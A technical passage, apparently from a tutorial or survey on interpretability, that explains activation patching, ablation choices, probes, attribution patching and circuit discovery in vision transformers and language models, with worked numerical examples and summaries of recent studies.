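Ablation needs only one image, but the investigator has to choose a replacement value, and the result depends on that choice. In the photograph from the zebra example, the stripe detector h is 1 and the logit is 1.5. Suppose that h is 1 in one training image out of ten and 0 in the rest, so its average is 0.1.

| Replacement for h | New value | Drop in the zebra logit |
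|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average over the training images | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Value from a photograph of a horse | 0 | 1.0 |
| Value from a photograph of a tiger | 1 | 0 |

Zero is a natural value for this detector, but not for every unit. If a unit's activation is always between 4 and 6, setting it to 0 produces a state that the later layers have never received, and the logit may fall sharply even if the unit's variation between images has no effect on it. Using the unit's average activation avoids values so far outside its range, although the average may also be a value that never occurs, like the 0.1 here. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses the median over the dataset, which would be 0 for the stripe detector.

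Resampled ablation takes the value from another image, so the value itself is always one that the network produces, but the result depends on which image is used. The result with the tiger image shows that h doesn't distinguish zebras from tigers, but it is easy to misread as "h has no effect". Averaging over many randomly chosen images gives the expected drop (0.9 here), while using one carefully matched image tests only the effect of what differs between the two images. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer matched pairs to zero or mean ablation, because matched pairs control for what the two inputs share and usually keep the network closer to its normal states.

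A fourth option is to add random noise to the input and use the result as the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with a matched replacement in language models. For a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", they either added strong noise to the representation of the landmark's name or replaced the name with "The Colosseum". They then restored five neighbouring layers at a time. In GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, which would suggest that the model retrieves the fact there. The peak was hardly visible with the replaced name. Across group sizes, it was two to five times as high with noise as with the replacement.

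In a smaller model, noise also made one component appear to harm a task it normally helps with. The component's usual activity largely disappeared under noise, so Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise pushed the model off-distribution. They call this evidence tentative. In some arithmetic tasks, the matched replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did. These results all come from language models, and an image classifier may tolerate noise better or worse. Still, a researcher with a good edited image has little reason to use noise instead.

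### Restoring and corrupting

The procedure above copies a clean activation into a corrupted run. If the clean result returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it, given the rest of the corrupted run. The reverse experiment copies a corrupted activation into the clean run. If the clean result disappears, the clean activation was necessary for it, given the rest of the clean run.

Restoring and corrupting can give different answers for the same reason that insertion and deletion do, because components can form OR gates or AND gates. The answers can also differ because of a component's position in the network. Suppose one unit detects ears, another detects a muzzle, and a third detects a head when both are active. Suppose also that the class logit depends only on the head unit.

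In the run on an image without a head, restoring only the ear unit or only the muzzle unit has no effect, because the other is still missing. Restoring the head unit brings back the full logit, even though the ear and muzzle units are still corrupted, because its stored value already contains the result of everything that came before it in the clean run. Corrupting any one of the three units in the clean run destroys the result.

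Restoration thus finds a set of components that the information passes through, while corruption finds the components along its path. A researcher who only restores activations might conclude that only the head unit matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a language-model version of this example and add that neither experiment shows that the resulting set is the smallest possible. Some components also normally lower the correct logit, so a proposed circuit that omits them can match or outperform the full network even if it also lacks components that help.

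### A transformer that counts

Activation patching shows which activations affect the output. A linear probe instead tests whether activations contain particular information, such as the number of objects. It is a simple classifier trained to predict that information from stored activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but the network may not use it.

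In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) applied both methods to a 12-layer vision transformer. They trained it to count between 1 and 10 black shapes on an empty background. Each shape was a square filling one patch or a rectangle filling three, so every patch was either completely black or completely empty. The model reached 100% accuracy on both training and test images.

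A model answers 2 for an image with a square A and a rectangle B, and 1 for a copy of the image without B. Copying the tokens at B's position from the first run into the second changes the second answer to 2, but only if the copying is done in the early layers. The effect in early layers is unsurprising, because patching there amounts to drawing the missing rectangle.

Surprisingly, copying square A's token from the two-object run into the one-object run in the middle layers also changes the answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse patch changes it from 2 to 1. Square A is in the same place in both images, so its token must differ between the runs because of information from elsewhere in the image. By the middle layers, the token carries some information about how many objects there are, and later layers use it.

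The probes gave almost the opposite picture.

| Measurement | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching the added object B | Changes the answer | No change | No change |
| Patching the shared object A | No change | Changes the answer | No change |
| Reading the count from object tokens | Poor | Rising but inaccurate | Over 90% correct |
| Patching the classification token | No change | No change | Changes the answer |
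| Reading the count from the classification token | Poor | Over 90% correct | Over 90% correct |

In the final layers, a probe can read the count from an object's token, but replacing that token doesn't change the answer. Replacing the classification token in the middle layers doesn't change the answer either, although the count can be read from it. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing information from the object tokens into the classification token at that stage, so the later layers overwrite the replacement. They describe this explanation as preliminary.

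The model computes its answer from the classification token alone, so changing a patch token after the last layer cannot affect it. The experiment shows that object tokens lose their influence several layers earlier. Patching the rectangle's tokens from an image with four objects into a copy with only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2 in the seventh to ninth layers, but had no effect in the last three.

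That experiment also shows that the middle-layer information is incomplete, because the patches moved the answer towards the other image's count without transferring the count itself. The rectangle's tokens came from an image with four objects, but the answer rose only to 2. Adding the token of one square raised it to 3 in the seventh and eighth layers, but adding the tokens of any two squares never raised it to 4.

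In the middle layers, the mismatch between weak probe results and strong patching effects may be smaller than it looks. The probe had to recover the exact count, while the patch only had to move the answer between neighbouring numbers. Patching a token that roughly separates "one" from "more than one" could therefore change the answer even if the probe couldn't read the exact count from that token. The probes were also linear and used one token at a time, so they would miss information spread over several tokens. The opposite mismatch, in which readable information has no effect, doesn't depend on the quality of the probe. Huang and Chang found the same patterns in 20 image pairs, but they used only one trained model and artificial images.

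### When replacing a cue's tokens stops working

The counting model suggests that patching can miss a shortcut the network uses. If the network has already moved the relevant information elsewhere, replacing the tokens where the shortcut appears will have no effect. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) measures how deep in the network this move happens for photographs.

They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on two datasets with built-in shortcuts. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. UrbanCars contains city and country cars and has two shortcuts, the background and an additional object. Each matches the type of car 95% of the time. Because the images in both datasets are built from separate layers, the researchers could change the shortcut without altering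 any pixel of the bird or car. They replaced each background with one of the opposite kind and removed the additional object by restoring the background behind it.

Let x be the original image, x∖q the version without the original cue q, and z_c the logit of the class predicted for x. At layer l, Wang and Lu replaced the activations at the cue's position with those from the run on x∖q and let the network continue. If z_c^(l) is the resulting logit, the withdrawability of the cue at that layer is

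W_l = (z_c(x) − z_c^(l)) / (z_c(x) − z_c(x∖q))

Suppose the waterbird logit is 6 for the original photograph and 4 with a land background. If replacing the background's tokens after layer 3 lowers the logit to 4.2, W is 0.9, so the replacement still removes most of the cue's effect. If the same replacement after layer 9 gives 5.7, W is 0.15. Before the first attention layer of a transformer, each token contains information about only its own patch, so replacing the tokens amounts to editing the image. W is then close to 1, but it can differ slightly because the cue may cover only part of a patch.

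Wang and Lu consider a cue locked in at the first layer where W is at most 0.20 and stays there for three consecutive layers. They measured depth on a scale from 0 for the first tested layer to 1 for the last.

| Images and network | Cues that locked in | Median depth | Middle half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 0.61 | 0.54–0.69 |
| Waterbirds, vision transformer | 93.1% | 0.57 | 0.50–0.65 |
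| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 0.66 | 0.57–0.75 |
| UrbanCars, vision transformer | 89.4% | 0.62 | 0.54–0.71 |

For the vision transformer, a depth of 0.57 is around the seventh of 12 layers. Wang and Lu kept only images in which changing the cue lowered the logit by at least 0.5, so the background affected the classifier's output in every case. Someone who replaced the background's tokens after the seventh layer would still typically see little change, and might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the background.

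They also measured, at each layer, what share of the total difference in activations between the two runs lay at the cue's position. In 80–89% of the cases where both changes occurred, this share fell to half its initial value before the cue locked in. In these cases, the difference spreads to other tokens while the original position still controls the effect.

Several checks support the basic finding. Replacing a background with another of the same kind, or replacing activations at random positions, did not produce the same pattern. Enlarging the replaced region delayed lock-in but didn't prevent it. When the new background was chosen by a second method, the depths for 2,312 images correlated at 0.79 with the original depths, and the median difference was 0.11. But the random-position check provides little evidence about most backgrounds, because the random regions had to be as large as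 the cue without overlapping it, which is impossible when a background fills more than half the image.

The result is more surprising in the ResNet-50 than in the vision transformer. In the transformer, Wang and Lu never replaced the classification token, so W must reach 0 after the last layer, and only the depth at which it falls is informative. A ResNet-50 ends by averaging all positions and applying a linear layer, so W after the last block is exactly the share of the logit change that arises at the cue's positions. If W is still below 0.20 there, more than 80% of a background's effect arises at the few positions over the bird. That would be surprising enough that the ResNet figures need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

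To avoid this kind of false negative, an investigator can first change the cue in the image and confirm that the output changes. They should then patch every layer in turn, starting with the first. If the effect of patching falls from 1 to 0, the effect has left the cue's position. Replacing the classification token as well, or all tokens, shows whether the effect is still present elsewhere.

### Removing a cue from the image or inside the network

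Wang and Lu also used their measurements to correct predictions. Their method, Evidence Reset, takes an image and the position of the cue. One small trained network chooses a layer, and another fills in that layer's activations at the cue's position from the surrounding ones, much as inpainting fills in pixels. The classifier stays unchanged. They compared Evidence Reset with changing the cue in the image, and with always resetting at the layer that worked best on validation images. The worst group is the combination of class and shortcut with the lowest accuracy, and aligned images are those where the shortcut agrees with the class.

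| Accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, aligned | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged classifier | 75.8 | 98.1 | 47.7 | 98.3 |
| Cue changed in the image | 85.7 | 93.0 | 63.8 | 90.7 |
| Reset at one fixed layer | 91.4 | 96.9 | 73.9 | 96.1 |
| Reset at a chosen layer | 93.8 | 97.2 | 77.3 | 96.5 |

The internal reset gives better accuracy in every column, but this doesn't show that the inside of the network is a better place to remove a cue. Wang and Lu trained the reset network on the correct labels, with between 2 and 4.4 million trainable parameters, while changing the image involves no training. Changing the image also puts in a background of the opposite kind. On an aligned image, this replaces a helpful cue with a misleading one, which could explain much of the lost accuracy.

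The comparison between the two resets is fairer because they use the same reconstruction network. Choosing the layer for each image added 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on UrbanCars. In a separate test of every layer, the best reset came before lock-in in 83–91% of cases.

Wang and Lu also report how much of the cue's influence remains after each correction, but these figures don't fit their definition. They take the distance between the corrected prediction and the prediction for the cue-free image, and divide it by the distance between the original prediction and the cue-free prediction. The result should be 1 for the unchanged classifier and close to 0 when the cue-free image is the input. The main comparison gives 0.89 and 0.92 for the unchanged classifier, and 0.36 and 0.41 for the cue-free image. The numbers are inconsistent unless the test used different replacement images, which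 could explain the 0.36 and 0.41, so it is safer to rely on the accuracies.

The plain edit is also more useful for explanation because it shows how the existing classifier responds to a different image, whereas the learned reset shows how the classifier responds to activations supplied by another trained network. CAAP scores patches by inserting their internal representations into a neutral image. Its evidence is closer to that from the plain edit because it copies activations that the classifier itself produced.

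### Activations that never occur naturally

Copying natural activations can still put a network in an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two units whose joint values always lie within a circle of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both occur naturally, but taking the first value from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which never occurs because it is 1.41r from the centre. They prove that for almost any natural range other than a box with sides parallel to the axes, some such swap produces a point outside the range.

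The same can happen when someone patches tokens. In the late layers of a transformer, the tokens over a bird may already carry information about the water around it. If someone then replaces the background tokens with tokens from a photograph taken on land, the two groups carry conflicting information in a way that no single photograph would produce.

Such a state can be harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part. It becomes a problem when it activates a unit that is otherwise silent. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with four inputs and three hidden units, where a positive total means class A. One of the hidden units computes

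max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

For natural examples of class A, such as (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), the sum is 0. For the class B examples (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), the sums are −1 and −2 respectively, so the unit is inactive for every natural input. To turn B into A, a researcher might add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B example becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and its sum rises to 0.5. The network now classifies it as A, as the researcher expected, but only because of a unit that no natural example of A activates. The experiment appears to confirm an explanation of A but does not show how the network normally recognises it.

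Researchers can detect this error by checking which units become active after the intervention and comparing them with natural runs that give the same answer. Grant and colleagues also advise repeating the intervention in other contexts, because an unusual activation may have no effect in one context but change the answer in another. In tests on language models, they found that three common methods moved activations away from their natural distribution. The tests show that this shift is common, but not that it usually invalidates the conclusions.

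In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether measuring how far a patched activation is from natural ones can catch the harmful cases. They added hidden pathways to four language models that stay inactive on every test sentence but can respond to interventions. Switching the pathways off showed exactly which interventions had succeeded because of them. They then scored each warning sign by the probability that it ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance.

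Distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a pronoun task, which is worse than guessing. It did not exceed 0.62 on any task. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than genuine interventions were, so a patched activation that looks normal does not prove that the mechanism is normal.

A check of the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later unit to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. More elaborate versions recovered some of these cases, but none was reliable for all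 models and tasks. The cases with out-of-range units are also easy by design, because the planted pathways produce the abnormal activity that the check looks for.

Kim and colleagues use a related idea in vision transformers. They ablate the features in a proposed circuit at one layer, then check whether the circuit's later features weaken, not only whether the final score changes. This tests whether the proposed connections carry the effect, but it doesn't specifically search for hidden pathways.

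### Components that compensate

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. In some language models, researchers have found backup components that do little in normal operation but take over when another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. If a component normally adds 2.0 to a logit and later components add back 1.4 after its removal, the measured drop is only 0.6.

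Ordinary redundancy and self-repair both produce a small effect when one component is ablated and a larger one when the alternatives are ablated too. In ordinary redundancy, the second component is already active before the ablation and its activity stays the same, whereas in self-repair its contribution rises afterwards. Comparing the activations of later components with and without the ablation distinguishes the two. Path patching can also measure a component's direct contribution by changing what it passes to the output while keeping later components at their original values.

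The evidence for self-repair comes from language models. Wang and Lu report something that looks like compensation between the two shortcuts in UrbanCars. Resetting only the background raised their measure of remaining reliance on the additional object from 1.00 to 1.05, and resetting only the object raised the measure for the background to 1.04. These changes are small given the uncertainty of 0.03. The measure also can't establish compensation. It compares the corrected prediction with the prediction for an image that lacks the object but still has the original background, so correcting the background can increase the distance even if the object's influence stays the same.

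### The dispute over subspace patching

The patches described so far replace whole units or tokens, but researchers often patch a direction instead. A direction is a weighted combination of many units, and patching one is useful because networks can spread a single property across those units. Distributed alignment search learns a direction that changes the output as intended when patched. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that this method can produce an illusion. According to Grant and colleagues' summary, the patch combines a part of the activation that doesn't affect later layers with a dormant part that doesn't vary between inputs but can affect the output.

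An example with two units shows how this works. Unit u is 1 for the clean image and −1 for the corrupted one, but no later layer uses it. Unit d determines the score, but it is 0 for every image. The state (u, d) is therefore (1, 0) for the clean image and (−1, 0) for the corrupted one. The two states differ by √2 along the direction (1, 1)/√2, which weights both units equally. If we patch only this direction, we add (1, 1) to the corrupted state, which changes it to (0, 1) and raises the score from 0 to 1.

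The network never uses u, and d carries no information, so this result wrongly suggests that the direction carries the information that the network uses. Further patches reveal the illusion here, because replacing u alone, d alone or both units together leaves the score at 0, whereas replacing only the part of the activation along the direction changes it. That patch also gives d a value that it never takes naturally.

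Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues. According to Liu and Chen, the two groups agree that such cases can be constructed but disagree about how often they arise in practice. When Liu and Chen trained the search on models with planted pathways that pushed units outside their normal range, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. A method that optimises for the expected answer will thus exploit such a pathway if one exists.

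In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, by contrast, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In an unmodified Qwen model, the share was about 30% for one grammar task, but only when the researchers prevented the search from using the directions that normally carry the information. These results suggest that the illusion is uncommon in ordinary use, but the check misses pathways whose units all stay within their normal range. The results also come only from language models, so they don't show how common the illusion is in image classifiers. Someone who patches a learned direction in a vision transformer can still repeat the experiment by patching the whole token. If patching the direction changes the class but patching the whole token doesn't, the direction is poor evidence of how the classifier works.

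## Estimating interventions from gradients

Exact activation patching takes one run of the network for every activation tested, so the number of runs depends on how finely the investigator divides the network. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a vision transformer to recognise sounds from spectrograms, which are images of a sound's frequencies over time. They then copied the output of each layer's MLP block (the small network that processes every token separately) from a vacuum-cleaner run into a rain run, one layer at a time. With 12 layers, this coarse division took only 12 patched runs. Patching any of the first three blocks changed the answer from rain to vacuum cleaner.

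Each MLP block of such a network contains 3,072 neurons, and every neuron takes a separate value for each of the 197 tokens. Patching these values one at a time would take about 7.3 million runs for a single pair of images. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda introduced the method for language models in *Attribution Patching* and calculated that it would be about 30,000 times faster than exact patching for testing every attention head of GPT-2 XL at every position in a 100-token text.

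### From a run to a slope

Let z be an activation in the run on the original image, z′ its value in the run on a reference image, and S(z) the score as a function of this one activation. Exact patching measures S(z′) − S(z). Attribution patching replaces the curve S with its tangent at z:

S(z′) ≈ S(z) + (z′ − z) · ∂S/∂z

Subtracting S(z) from both sides gives the estimate:

S(z′) − S(z) ≈ (z′ − z) · ∂S/∂z

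For an activation with many numbers, such as a patch token, the estimate is the sum of these products. The two forward passes, one per image, give z and z′ for every activation in the network. The backward pass gives every slope, because backpropagation computes the derivatives for the inner layers before it reaches the pixels.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) points out that the formula is essentially gradient × input with a reference, applied inside the network. It therefore has the same problem with saturation. In the zebra example, the uncapped sum of the two stripe patches, u = a + b, is 2 in the photograph and 0 in the blank image. Replacing 2 with 0 lowers the score by 1.0, but attribution patching predicts no change because min(1, u) is flat at u = 2.

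| Calculation | Slope | Change in u | Effect of the stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | – | 2 | 1.0 |
| Gradient at the photograph | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient at the blank image | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Average gradient along the path | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Average over five points | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |

The gradient at the blank image estimates the effect of the reverse experiment, copying u = 2 into the run on the blank. It predicts a rise of 2.0, twice the true value. Computing the estimate in both directions takes only one more backward pass and can help detect such errors. If the two estimates differ a lot, either the slope changes between the two activation values or the activation's effect depends on the rest of the image, and an exact run is worthwhile. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the slope may change in between and then return to its starting value.

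Averaging the slope along the path from the blank to the photograph, as integrated gradients does for pixels, gives the right answer, 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. Averaging over five evenly spaced points gives 0.8, because only two of them lie below the cap.

The choice of output measure can also make every estimate zero. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the class probabilities have moved from their original values. It is 0 in the unpatched run and can't go lower, so its gradient there is 0 for every activation. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) avoids this by using measures such as the logit difference.

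### Scoring connections with EAP and EAP-IG

Finding a circuit requires knowing which components matter and which connections between them matter. A transformer's components are its MLP blocks and its attention heads, which compute attention in parallel within a layer. Each component adds its output to a running total for each token, which later components read. A connection is therefore the part of a component's input that comes from a particular earlier component, and path patching replaces only that part.

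Syed and colleagues applied attribution patching to these connections and named the method edge attribution patching (EAP). For a sender s and a receiver r, the score is

EAP(s → r) = (z′_s − z_s) · ∂S/∂(input of r)

Each sender needs only one difference and each receiver only one gradient, so a single backward pass provides the gradients for every pair. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The connections with the largest absolute scores form the proposed circuit.

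On three language tasks, EAP recovered previously known circuits better on average than ACDC, a search based on exact patching. But Syed and colleagues found that its individual estimates were poor, with an R² of only 0.27 between estimated and exact effects on a task about completing Python documentation. The largest estimates were too high because the score levelled off between the original and the replaced activation. A ranking can thus be useful even when the estimates used to produce it are inaccurate. Running ACDC on only the connections that EAP had kept improved the result further.

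Hanna and colleagues adapted the averaging from integrated gradients to this setting. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the two inputs in several steps, runs a forward and a backward pass on each blend, and uses the average gradient in the EAP formula. For images, the blends fade from the reference to the photograph. They use five steps, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much computation as EAP, regardless of the number of connections. On six language tasks, its circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's, although circuits chosen by exact patching were sometimes better.

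EAP-IG isn't exact even with infinitely many steps, because blending the images changes all activations at once, while a patch changes only one. Suppose a score is p × q, and both units are 1 in the photograph and 0 in the blank. Setting p to 0 in the photograph lowers the score by 1, which the ordinary gradient predicts correctly. But along the blended path, the slope for p equals q, which averages 0.5, so EAP-IG predicts a drop of only 0.5. Blending p alone and keeping q at 1 would fix this, but it would take several runs for each activation, more than exact patching needs.

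### Exact and estimated circuits in vision transformers

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, compared these estimates with exact patching in image classifiers. Their method, Vi-CD, searches for the connections that a vision transformer needs to recognise one class:

1. Take 128 photographs of the class that the classifier recognises. Pair each with a copy in which software has cut out the object and inpainted the gap.
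2. Run the classifier on the photographs, but replace what one connection carries with its value from the inpainted copies.
3. If the target logit changes by less than a threshold, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise, restore the connection.
4. Move on to the next connection, keeping all earlier replacements.
5. Measure how often the classifier still recognises the photographs when only the remaining connections carry their original values.

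The experiments used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and a ViT-B trained on ImageNet. On the ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits kept nearly perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy, and using 3, 5 or 10 steps made little difference. EAP did barely better on the ViT-B than removing connections at random.

This is strong evidence against relying on EAP's ranking in such a network, but errors in the gradients may not explain the whole gap. Vi-CD also tests each connection after removing others, while EAP and EAP-IG score all of them once, in the intact network. If two connections carry the same stripe signal and either is enough, exact patching of each one alone would also give 0, so a ranking by exact effects could discard both. After Vi-CD removes one, removing the other would change the output, so Vi-CD keeps it.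 Żukowska and colleagues did not test a ranking by exact single effects, so their results don't separate the benefit of exact measurement from that of retesting.

The image pairs also limit what a circuit can reveal. Because the background is the same in both images, a connection that carries only information about grass has nearly the same value in both runs, so Vi-CD removes it even if the classifier relies on grass. The accuracy figures cover only photographs of the target class, so they don't show whether a circuit would reject other classes. Another experiment partly addresses this by showing that circuits that combined the connections for two classes could tell those classes apart without further training.

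Exact search requires a lot of computation. To reduce the number of connections, Vi-CD treats all the attention heads in a layer as one receiver. This leaves about 2,000 connections in a ViT-B, which has the same layout as GPT-2 small. Testing each one on 128 photographs takes roughly 260,000 forward passes for one class, whereas EAP takes 384 passes for the same images.

### How far to trust a single circuit

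When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search with other photographs of the same class, they got somewhat different circuits. They measured overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either, and it was between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share 75 at an overlap of 0.6 and about 89 at 0.8. Larger samples of photographs gave more consistent circuits.

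The researchers attribute the differences to redundancy in the network. This fits the stripe example, where the search keeps whichever connection it tests last. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation with 75 circuits from five language models. The circuits for a copying task differed in structure, but circuits found on common words also worked on rare ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A connection's absence from one circuit is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use it. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections selected in most runs.

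Żukowska and colleagues also tested whether changing a circuit changes behaviour in the expected way. CLIP models often misclassify a photograph if someone writes the name of another class on it. They searched for the connections responsible by using images with and without the added word. They then estimated the direction in which the text shifts the activations at the senders of those connections, and subtracted the part of each activation that pointed that way.

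| OpenCLIP on ImageNet (%) | Large text | Small text | Text along the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds, before | 39.1 | 39.4 | 39.5 |
| Attack succeeds, after | 2.8 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Accuracy without text, before | 57.0 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Accuracy without text, after | 55.8 | 55.7 | 49.9 |

The researchers chose the strength of the subtraction to cut successful attacks by 90%, so the drop in attacks partly reflects that choice. Accuracy on ordinary images fell only slightly, except when the text ran along the border, and this result is more informative. Applying the same procedure to random connections reduced attacks much less for a similar loss of accuracy, which suggests that the circuit carries the effect of the text. But the researchers did not repeat the test with circuits from EAP-IG, so the test doesn't show that the correction requires exact patching.

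Their comparison also leaves out relevance patching, a method for language models that replaces the gradients with signals from layer-wise relevance propagation. In the zebra example, the basic propagation rule treats the cap as multiplication by h/u = 0.5, so a single backward pass gives an estimate of 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. But for the equivalent detector 1 − max(0, 1 − u), the estimate is 0, as it is for relevance propagation on pixels. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the method works well in a vision transformer.

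### Two robot models, two results

Estimates that work in one network can fail in another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They kept the images fixed and changed the instruction, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, swapping "left" and "right" or deleting the text. They then patched the attention outputs in selected layers of the part that generates the movements, and compared the exact effects of patching with the estimated effects.

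For GR00T N1.7, the estimates agreed closely with exact patching, with a Pearson correlation of 0.946. For π0.5, there was no significant correlation (r = 0.089, p = 0.49). When the instruction reversed a direction, the π0.5 estimates for four layers were slightly positive, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while exact patching showed much larger negative effects. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so these cases don't explain the lack of correlation.

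The models take in language differently. GR00T N1.7 has separate attention layers for reading the output of its vision-language model, and only some of these layers read the instruction. In π0.5, the movement generator and the vision-language model share attention throughout. Wulff and Cangelosi offer this difference only as a possible explanation, because the models also differ in other ways. Neither model is an image classifier, so the correlations don't carry over to one. They do show that the check is still needed on each new transformer, even after a good result on another.

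### Where the estimates go wrong

The accuracy of a gradient estimate depends on the size of the activation being replaced. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found good estimates for the outputs of single attention heads and bad ones for the residual stream, the running total at a token. A patch token between layers of a vision transformer is also a running total. Layer normalisation makes large replacements hard to estimate. For example, it turns the token (3, 1) into (1, −1) and the token (1, 3) into (−1, 1), so replacing one with the other flips the sign of both outputs. But small changes to (3, 1) don't affect the output, so the gradient there is zero and so is the estimate. Real tokens have hundreds of numbers and are rarely such an extreme case, but the same problem affects them.

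Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identify two further reasons in *AtP* why attribution patching overlooks important components. One is that attention weights saturate like the stripe detector, so a weight close to 1 hardly responds to small changes. They therefore recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

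Opposing effects can also cancel. Suppose an activation raises a logit by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through later layers, for a net effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce such errors by repeating the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates.

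An investigator can't reliably spot bad estimates by looking at the component alone. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that most of the error comes from the curvature of the final output, which has almost no correlation (0.04) with the curvature of a neuron's own response. They propose adding a term for the output's curvature to the estimate. For GPT-2 on a task about names, this lowered the error for the five most important heads from 18.1% to 12.0%, and to 3.0% when they split the change into five steps. For Pythia-410M, however, the single-step correction raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%.

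The correction doesn't change the estimate for the zebra, because the curve has zero slope and zero curvature at u = 2. Zhang and Wang also use the curvature term, divided by the estimate, as a warning score. By convention, the score flags any estimate of exactly zero, so it would flag this one without correcting it. The correction takes one forward and two backward passes per component, while exact patching takes a single forward pass, so measuring the effect is usually simpler for someone who can run the patch.

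### Which estimates to check, and how many

Patching every activation exactly is the safest choice when there are a few thousand or fewer. A small vision transformer, for example, has 2,352 combinations of patch token and layer, and gradient estimates are least trustworthy for these activations. Estimates are more useful for neurons and for connections between individual heads.

A budget of about 256 exact runs per layer is a reasonable start. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, used this number in three language models, the largest of which has tens of thousands of neurons in each layer. They divided the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of the estimate, tested a small sample from every group, and used the rest of the budget to test the neurons with the largest estimates. They then shifted all unchecked estimates by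 the median error in the sample. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time on the largest estimates alone. A sample of 32 or 64 neurons was enough, and increasing it to 128 did not consistently improve the results.

When Zhang and colleagues used the errors of the largest estimates, instead of the sample, to correct the other estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings. But checking only the largest estimates was almost as reliable as the full method for finding the ten strongest neurons. For someone who mainly wants to find the strongest components, the sample is therefore more useful for testing the ranking than for correcting the estimates.

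For one layer of a ViT-B, with 3,072 neurons, the working rule is as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of each neuron on a logit difference, replacing its value in all tokens at once.
2. Patch a random sample of 64 neurons exactly, eight from each of eight groups ordered by the size of the estimate. Include estimates of zero.
3. If the signs or the ranking disagree badly, as for π0.5, discard the estimates. Patch whole layers exactly, then divide the ones that matter.
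4. Otherwise, patch the 192 neurons with the largest remaining estimates, in descending order. Continue beyond 192 if the last ones still have effects large enough to matter.
5. Patch random halves of the unchecked neurons together, and compare each result with the sum of their estimates.

The last step is necessary because a sample of 64 neurons has about an even chance of missing a problem that affects 1% of the layer, or about 30 neurons. Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of neurons to limit the chance of missing a large effect. This can also reveal redundancy, since removing two interchangeable neurons together causes a drop in the score that removing either one alone does not. Ten random halves of the layer have a 94% chance of including any given pair together at least once. If patching a half changes the score by much more or less than the estimates for its neurons predict,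 the investigator can keep dividing it and patching the parts to find the neurons responsible.

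## Scoring explanations and comparing methods

An investigator can check a gradient estimate against an exact run, because both give the change in the same score. But nobody has a correct heatmap to compare a new one with, so researchers judge heatmaps indirectly. They usually remove pixels in the heatmap's order and record how fast the classifier's output falls, or they measure how well the heatmap covers the object. Both kinds of evaluation involve choices that can affect which method scores best.

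### Deletion and insertion curves

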